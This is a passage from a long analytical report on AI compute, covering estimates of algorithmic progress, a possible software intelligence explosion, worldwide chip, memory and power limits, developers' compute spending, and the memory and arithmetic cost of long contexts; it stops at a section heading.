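Developers who can't get more chips can still train a better model if they find a more efficient way to train it. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by choosing a score and comparing how much compute it took to reach that score in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012. By 2019, training a network to the same accuracy took 1/44 as much compute, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips that followed Moore's law and doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved by a factor of 11, making the combined gain nearly 500-fold.

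*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that choosing an easy target score instead of a hard one can change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten. Developers can soon reach an easy target with old methods and a little more compute, which makes new methods look less important.

### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each weight and training token counts for more every year as methods improve. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. Over nine years the trend implies a 22,000-fold reduction, though they caution that nothing in their data shows a reduction of even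 10,000-fold. The compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold in the same period, so extra compute contributed more than better algorithms did.

Most individual tests become too easy within a year or two, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 of them into a single capability scale. The paper estimates how much compute it takes to climb this scale with unchanged methods by using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes trained in the same way. On average, multiplying the compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. The best models were gaining 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. Getting that gain from compute alone would take exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times as much, so algorithms were improving about sixfold a year. But the estimates differ widely between the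 three generations of Llama, and the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

Another method tracks how fast training compute falls among models that reach a given level of capability. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used it in 2025 and got a median of 16-fold a year and a best guess of 20-fold, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. This method measures how much less compute developers need to catch up with existing models, and one unusual pair of models can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute fell at that rate every month, it would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

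Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can also make the savings from better algorithms look larger than they are. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models, not of training them. The price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. But the price of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer.

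| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training | 3× | 1.8× to 6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Training | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Use | 3× | Not stated |

The newsletter's figure is a best guess by someone who worked on the 2024 estimate and no longer trusts that estimate much, partly because of an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill argues that without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

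Ho and colleagues estimate that if training runs stopped growing, models would improve by about 0.3 points a year on the 2025 capability scale, compared with 0.55 points for the best models with growing compute. Algorithms alone would therefore sustain a little over half the recent rate of progress, but only if they kept improving at the same rate without larger training runs.

### Improvements that pay off at scale

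There is good reason to doubt that they would. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million weights, and replaced modern components with older ones. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

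They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. With *C* as the training compute in FLOP, their results fit these formulas:

- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / *C*⁰·⁰⁹³
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / *C*⁰·⁰⁶⁷

A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows. The formulas imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget used for 2023, the projected gain from switching to an early transformer is 352-fold.

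Hoffmann's discovery that developers should train models with fewer weights on more text also matters more in larger runs, and accounts for another factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360 at the 2023 budget, but only about 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives over ten years.

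A company could seem to be inventing better algorithms when it was only buying more chips. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains larger and larger models with the same mixture-of-experts design. The algorithm appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no improvement when measured against ordinary transformers.

The totals are very uncertain. The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation over more than four orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can put the total gain as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, which might do better with as much tuning.

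However, the study may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which their advantage grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes relies heavily on these experiments. Apart from the transformer itself and the correction to the balance of weights and text, he thinks better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold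 reduction. Byrnes suggests that it might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

He chose these factors to show that his account could explain the total, so they aren't independent evidence for it. He also says he has no experience training language models. But he is right that fitting software to hardware can't keep producing large gains on the same chip forever, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time.

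The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter also attributes much of the progress to data. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, which seems far too much for the differences in their design. Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with examples written by experts or other models. Better data could also explain why models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which scale can't. The essay leaves open whether data and scale together account for the measured rates, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

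### What a missing algorithm could unlock

These results weaken McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level AI. The formulas for transformers and LSTMs give the same loss at around 10¹³ FLOP, which would take a 1-MIPS machine about four months. Below that, the transformer does worse. This crossing point is rough because the fits cover only runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP or more, but Ho and colleagues also noted in 2024 that older designs can be more efficient at small scales. An AI researcher in 1980 who had the design of today's models would have gained little or nothing from it. McCarthy could still be right about some different kind of program.

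More recent hardware had much more unused potential. If Byrnes's breakdown of the nanochat saving is roughly right, better software and training text account for a factor of 100, so with them OpenAI's chips could have trained a model like GPT-2 in under two hours instead of a week.

The argument for a compute overhang today is that companies might again be adding chips while an important algorithm remains undiscovered, so capability would jump when somebody found it. If the algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a later discovery causes a bigger jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute budgets. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, the switch would have increased efficiency about 350-fold in one step.

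But larger budgets also make such a method easier to notice. Forethought points out that even a very poor implementation of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM in 2026. An algorithm that needs no more than today's compute to outperform current methods should therefore be found fairly soon, unless it differs so much from them that few people try it.

The clearest evidence for an overhang would be a new method that greatly improves what existing chips can do. Reasoning models are a modest example. Epoch AI's essay reports that early ones improved scores on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, although they need more compute to answer each question. Stronger evidence would be a model that reasoned like an educated adult after training on a human lifetime's worth of words, with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Improvements that require larger training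 runs or large new collections of expert examples are weaker evidence, because the existing chips alone were not enough.

Byrnes connects the question to an older debate about how quickly a field uses up its easy improvements. One view, which he associates with Christiano, is that developers soon come close to the best they can do with a given approach, data and hardware. The other is that many improvements remain, which would take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute. He thinks the history of language models favours the first view. If so, a large overhang would have to come from a new approach. Byrnes expects such an approach, but so far the brain is the only evidence that it is possible.

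### Finding better algorithms takes chips too

Even if today's chips could run a much better algorithm, researchers may need more of them to discover it. Economists often use a function of the kind that Hanson found missing from Moravec's model. For a factory, *K* is machinery, *L* is labour and *Y* is output:

*Y* = (½*K*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ

For AI research, *K* is compute, *L* is the amount of thinking that people or AI systems do, and *Y* is the speed of algorithmic progress. The number *r* determines how easily one input can replace the other. If *r* is negative, they are complements, so unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of chips speeds up research only to a certain point. With *K* set at 1 and *L* infinite, *L*ʳ falls to zero and *Y* reaches its maximum of 2 to the power −1/*r*:

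| *r* | Maximum speed-up with the same chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | No limit |

Forecasters use this model to ask whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, the systems find better algorithms, which make them more capable and allow more copies to run on the same chips, so the next improvements come faster. Critics at Epoch AI argued that limited compute would soon stop this acceleration. They had no measurement of *r* for AI research, so they cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a value of −0.4.

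In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that the economic studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to machinery varies by only a factor of about two, while automated research could increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but don't measure the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and considers values of *r* between −0.2 and 0 the most likely.

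Davidson's most important point is that research needs experiments, and a better algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A critic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. He responds that the world can now run fewer of these than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

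The work on scale undermines this response. If much of the measured progress came from running the transformer with more compute, the measured rate could have stayed high while new discoveries became rarer. Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A transformer tested at 10¹³ FLOP would have looked no better than an LSTM. But by about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a millionth of the 2023 budget, its advantage was already nearly eightfold, so researchers would not have needed a frontier-sized run to see that it was worth pursuing.

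The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that algorithms could add five orders of magnitude to effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. The newsletter essay, which predicts strong bottlenecks, gives a similar jump about a 15% chance.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the feedback loop in more detail. In the model, an AI company has a fixed number of chips and researchers, and its AI systems gradually take over research tasks. Progress can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of inference compute both rise fast enough. If only the share rises, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and if only efficiency rises, progress is limited by the tasks that humans still do.

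He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two needed to sustain the feedback loop. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, though he warns against treating this share as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, so the disagreement over rates of algorithmic progress is also the main uncertainty about the loop. His central assumption is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of improvement rates kept accelerating, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

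The model counts only the inference compute that AI researchers run on. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of those chips would stop the acceleration. Tadepalli writes that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) study automated research in a similar framework, but focus on how strongly progress responds to its inputs overall instead of building up the answer from individual tasks. He also cites estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025) of how well thinking can replace compute in AI research. These range from not at all to quite easily, so nobody can yet say whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

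## Where the total supply of chips, memory and power still limits AI

An eight-chip server can run a model with a trillion weights, and companies have installed millions of suitable chips. Whether there are enough depends on how many people want answers at once, how long their requests are, and how many chips developers keep for research.

### One model for the whole world

In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world could produce if everyone used the same model. They chose Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, and assumed it ran on every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025. Those 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, in about 48,000 racks, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

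Those racks have about 800,000 terabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, that could hold 1.6 million copies of the model, with no room for anything else. Hundreds of users share each copy, so the racks can serve far more people than the one large city they could serve if every user needed a separate copy.

Emberson and Sevilla multiplied their corrected speed for each kind of rack by the number of racks. They required at least 35 tokens a second for each user, roughly the slowest speed people find acceptable. Dividing the totals by 35 gives the most people the chips could serve at once:

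| Size of request | Output tokens per second | People served at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out (general use) | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out (coding agents) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out (long agent sessions) | 500 million | 14 million |

A request with 16 times as much input cuts the number of people served by a factor of 40.

Demand is harder to estimate. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. The research group Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. The chips could supply 5 billion a second even if every token were output, except with the longest requests.

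Emberson and Sevilla also considered what would happen if other programmers used AI as heavily as those at Apple and Meta. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 and the input they require. Meta's employees average about a million output tokens a day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in one survey used AI daily. If the same share of all engineers used AI at Meta's rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, or 4 billion at Apple's rate.

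At the longest request size, the highest estimate of demand in that range is eight times what the chips could supply, but this probably overstates the shortage. The estimate of Apple's use assumes that there are 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens and that the system has already stored 80% of the input from earlier steps. The supply estimate assumes the chips process every request from scratch. With 25,000-token requests, the chips could meet even the highest estimate of demand.

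They might not do so for long. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while its measures of demand have been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand would overtake a supply that starts at 6 billion tokens a second in under five months if demand starts at 4 billion, and in a little over three years if it starts at 200 million.

Emberson and Sevilla conclude that a compute crunch is likely near. They expect the price of tokens from the largest models to rise, leading companies to reserve those models for work that justifies the cost, such as programming. Everyday users would move to smaller models, but these are improving so fast that users might not lose access to any capabilities they have now. Anthropic had already reduced quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times.

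### Memory and the links between chips

Adding up FLOP/s gives a poor estimate of how many agents the world's chips can run. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In the calculation, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens of context already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic speed, but also on memory capacity, memory bandwidth, communication between chips and support for low-precision numbers. By this measure one GB300 can serve as many requests as eight of Nvidia's older H200s, although it is much less than eight times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

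Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the 8-bit arithmetic capacity.

Memory matters so much because an agent keeps returning to the same long context. SemiAnalysis explains that the stored results of long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of these results to slower memory or disks and fetch them back efficiently. Operators also try to send each new request to the machines that already hold the earlier part of the conversation.

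The index measures potential, and real machines achieve less. When Epoch AI checked it with a newer model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted number of tokens. Growth in total agent capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if sales continue to grow at that rate, the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold. Replacing an H200 with a GB300 brings an eightfold gain, but the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, brings only about a 2.2-fold gain.

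### What developers pay

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports a $10 billion figure from Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale.

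Half of that bill went on short-term capacity. Anthropic usually reserves computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says demand exceeded what it had reserved, so it bought $5 billion worth at much higher prices. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid so much extra for chips it didn't need, though a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to describe its products as oversubscribed.

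Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but rose by only about 45% in the third. A chip shortage would also slow revenue growth, and it would better explain the expensive short-term purchases. If demand does level off, Anthropic will have more computing capacity than it needs. It has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing, with about $70 billion due within a year.

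### Factories and power stations

The chip industry had unusual slack when the AI boom began. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The essay says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, which implies a total closer to 200-fold.

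Chip supply is still growing quickly, though more slowly than during the surge of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Its third-quarter shipments equalled 2 million H100s, more than all of Colossus 2.

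Memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than arithmetic throughput at 3.4-fold, according to the May estimates. This should ease the bandwidth limit on long requests for a while. But memory bandwidth and capacity don't always increase together. A GB300 rack has more memory than a GB200 rack but reads it no faster.

New chips also need electricity. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimate that its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Computing per watt therefore rose by only about a third each year through more efficient hardware, and the rest of the growth required more power. Artificial Analysis now rate AI systems by the number of agents they can support per megawatt.

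Getting that power means connecting to the grid, which can require new lines and power stations. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need and to use less power when demand peaks. Anthropic is still working out what to do about centres it leases.

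### Whether long reasoning costs too much

These shortages would matter more if each advance in AI required models to reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of long reasoning will slow progress. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for reasoning with every answer. If a model improves by thinking ten times as long, the same chips can answer only a tenth as many questions. Gundlach and colleagues measured a rise in the price of running the best models, which is consistent with Ord's argument.

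Epoch AI argues that the burden is temporary because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. The estimate is based on the price of answering a multiple-choice science question with a model that scores at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, so the cost of a week's work by an agent may not fall as fast.

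The dispute depends on whether developers lengthen the reasoning as fast as they cut its cost. If they do, the newest results will always be expensive, even as last year's become cheap. Epoch AI's argument is the stronger one for bounded problems. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 74 for $218, which was already cheap, and a later model should solve it for less. Ord's argument is more persuasive for agents that work for days on ordinary jobs, where an employer will compare the bill with a salary.

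### Users, experiments and the best model

Users are the first to notice a shortage, when they face quotas, higher prices or a smaller model, as Anthropic's customers already have. A shortage limits how many people can use a model at once, but it doesn't affect whether a chip can support human-level reasoning.

Scarcity also reduces the number of experiments researchers can run. The evidence is how Anthropic divides its computing. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, who paid it $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Each dollar of compute for customers brought in almost $7, and the company says that customers wanted more than it could supply. It still kept two thirds of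 its computing for other purposes, so it must expect a great deal from more research and training. This suggests that chips still limit progress, although the customers it turned away might have paid less than average, and the filing doesn't separate experiments from large training runs.

The coding agents that AI researchers use are adding to the competition for chips. Epoch AI finds that the value of the agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't continue for long.

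A shortage affects peak capability less directly. It hardly changes what the best existing model can do on one hard problem, because a few hundred dollars can still buy the necessary computing. But it could limit the size of the next model. Training compute for leading models has been growing fivefold a year and total capacity only 3.3-fold, so the largest runs need a rising share of the world's chips. If the largest run used 2% of them now and both trends continued, the largest run five years later would need about 16%.

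The leading companies don't use most of the world's AI computing today, so developers have some room to increase their share. How much room they have depends on where they are. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A company that could train a much larger model may still choose a smaller one if it lacks the chips to serve the larger one to its customers.

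## What a longer context costs in memory and computation

When long requests double in length, the same chips can serve fewer than half as many people, because attention makes computation grow faster than length. A longer context also needs more memory for a larger KV cache. If AI systems mainly lack context, these computation and memory requirements largely determine whether more hardware would provide it.

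### How attention works

In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what the token needs from the rest of the text, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value holds the information it passes on. Suppose the text so far is "The cup fell off the table and it". To process the last word, the model takes three steps:

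1. It compares the query for "it" with the key of each earlier token, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A closer match gives a higher score.
2. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. "Cup" might get 0.7 and "table" 0.1.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its proportion and adds up the results. The total updates the numbers that represent "it", which now include information about a cup.

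A layer has many attention heads, which perform these steps in parallel with different queries. One head might connect pronouns with nouns while another matches brackets in a program. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

The thousandth token takes about a thousand comparisons per head, and the millionth takes about a million. A text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons per head in total. A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, but its cache is only ten times as large, because each token adds the same number of keys and values.

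In short texts, attention's comparisons between tokens add little computation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, which takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Attention adds about 8 million FLOP for each earlier token, so it takes as much computation as the weights once there are around 100,000 earlier tokens. In total, attention takes five times as much computation as the weights for a text of a million tokens, and fifty times as much for ten million.

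### How much memory each token takes

For ordinary attention, the size of the cache follows from the model's design:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 in the formula counts the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes, so each token takes up 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte. A million tokens take up 516 gigabytes, more than the model's weights at one byte each. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a calculation by the start-up Magic AI that storing 100 million tokens for one user of this model would require 638 H100 chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that is 51 terabytes, close to the 52 given by the formula.

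The chip also has to reread each user's cache for every token it generates, and batching doesn't reduce the amount of data read per user. For a user with a million tokens of context, generating 50 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B requires 26 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. A GB200 rack has enough bandwidth for about 22 such users.

More recent models need far less memory. Epoch AI's timings for Kimi K2.6 imply about 34,000 bytes per token, a fifteenth of Llama's figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a much smaller cache in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its technical report on an open-weight model with 552 billion weights and 40 layers. The cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token. The formula would give about 164,000 bytes for a 40-layer model with a common design of 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number.

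The formula doesn't fit this model directly, but we can do a similar calculation from the model's design. Each stored entry has 512 4-bit numbers, plus one byte of scaling information for every 16 numbers, for a total of 288 bytes. The whole network stores the equivalent of about three entries per token, even though 38 of its 40 layers use them.

Once the weights are loaded at one byte each, a GB200 rack has room left for about 25 contexts of a million tokens with Llama's cache, or about 14,000 with DeepSeek's.

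### Experience measured in tokens

A million tokens is about ten times the length of the first Harry Potter book, but it may be very little compared with what someone learns in a job. If a person reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, three years of experience comes to about 44 million tokens.

Epoch AI assume a higher rate. They allow 30,000 tokens a day for reading, about the length of three research papers, and 60,000 for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech. They round the total up to 100,000 a day, or about 35 million a year.

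Recording a computer screen takes far more tokens. At two images a second and 250 tokens per image, a million tokens lasts about 33 minutes. Epoch AI say that 10 billion tokens would cover eight months, which assumes recording day and night. With eight-hour days and 240 working days a year, they would cover nearly three years.

The table shows only how much memory the cache for each kind of record would take up, since none of these models accepts more than about a million tokens.

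| | Tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full window | 1 million | 0.5 TB | 34 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Three years at 40,000 a day | 44 million | 23 TB | 1.5 TB | 39 GB |
| Three years at 100,000 a day | 110 million | 57 TB | 3.7 TB | 98 GB |
| Three working years of screen recordings | 10 billion | 5,400 TB | 350 TB | 9 TB |

A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory and a GB300 rack has 20.7. With Llama's cache, neither could hold the text record, even at the lower estimate. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra NVL576 system, with about 147 terabytes, could hold six copies. With DeepSeek's cache, a single GB200 chip could hold four such records, but one person's screen recordings would still fill most of a rack.

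Neither way of counting is a good measure of experience. The text estimates leave out whatever a person never puts into words, such as what a program's menus look like or which colleague to ask about a bug. The recordings include all of that, but most of their images are nearly identical to the one before. Storing only the changes would save a lot of tokens, although a screen full of small text probably needs more than 250 tokens per image.

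### Cheaper attention and what it gives up

The simplest way to shrink the cache is to let several heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if every head had its own set. The heads in a group lose some independence because they all have to search the same keys. Kimi K2.6 goes further with a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, from which the model can reconstruct every head's keys and values.

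This saves memory but hardly any arithmetic. By Epoch AI's formula, attention in Kimi K2.6 still takes about 8 million FLOP for each earlier token, the same as in Llama 3.1 405B.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's previous generation of models, describes a way to shorten the list of entries itself. The model merges the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens. Some layers merge the entries for four tokens at a time, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, and others merge much larger groups. An average can't preserve everything in the original entries, so details of the older text may be lost. The model also keeps unmerged entries for the most recent tokens, which usually matter most for predicting the next one.

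Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic by ignoring most of the context. A small component called an indexer gives every stored entry a quick, low-precision score, and the full attention step then uses only the highest-scoring entries (512 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). If the indexer gives a relevant entry a low score, that layer can't use it. Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache, because a later token might need any entry.

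The indexer still has to score the whole context for every new token, so its work over a complete text also grows with the square of the length, though each comparison takes much less computation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also limits this work in the second half of the network, where one layer searches the full context and selects a pool of promising entries, about 16,000 in the report's example, and the later layers search only that pool.

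The new model saves most of its memory by sharing entries between layers. Some layers compute their own entries, others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own choice of which to read, and the rest reuse both the entries and the choice. The model also stores the entries in 4 bits instead of 8. DeepSeek reports that the lower precision reduces quality only marginally, but it keeps 8 bits for the most recent tokens, where rounding does more harm.

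Together these methods greatly reduce memory use and computation. With a million tokens of context, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 uses 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about a quarter as much cache as its predecessor, V4-Flash, and lengthening its context from 4,000 to a million tokens increases the arithmetic for each token it writes by only a quarter. It also uses half as many active weights to read a prompt as to write, because most of the prompt passes through only the first half of the network.

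DeepSeek says that the newer model performs better than V4-Flash despite the smaller cache. The compression may still have reduced the model's ability, because the newer model also has nearly twice as many weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those differences could have more than made up for any loss.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a single square table of numbers in each head. Each new token adds the product of its key and value to the table, and multiplying the table by a query gives a blend of the values whose keys match the query. With a head dimension of 128, the table holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and it stays that size however long the text becomes. State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, also carry forward a fixed amount of information and let older material fade, as did the LSTMs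 that transformers replaced.

The total arithmetic then grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But a million tokens have to share the space of 64, so similar keys interfere with one another and the model may be unable to recover an exact name or number from far back. Developers therefore usually combine linear-attention layers with full-attention ones. In Kimi Linear, a model from 2025, three of every four layers use linear attention, which cuts the cache by three quarters, though it still grows with the context. The Chinese developer MiniMax built a model mostly from linear-attention layers in January 2025, but went back to full attention in October after finding that more efficient designs did worse at reasoning that takes several steps.

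The last method shortens the text instead of changing the network. When an agent's context is nearly full, the software has the model write a summary, deletes the old text and continues from the summary. This works with any model and reduces both memory use and arithmetic, but the summary may omit details that turn out to be needed later. A related method deletes individual words that are easy to predict from the rest. AI Central's *The Memory Problem* reports that Microsoft's LLMLingua tools can cut a text to as little as a twentieth of its length this way with little loss of performance.

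Epoch AI accept that a written summary is a poor way to store know-how. They suggest a model could use idle time to review its recent experience and improve what it keeps, or developers could train a compact KV cache to hold knowledge that is hard to put into words. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* presents the larger context window partly as a way to summarise less often.

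### How context windows have grown

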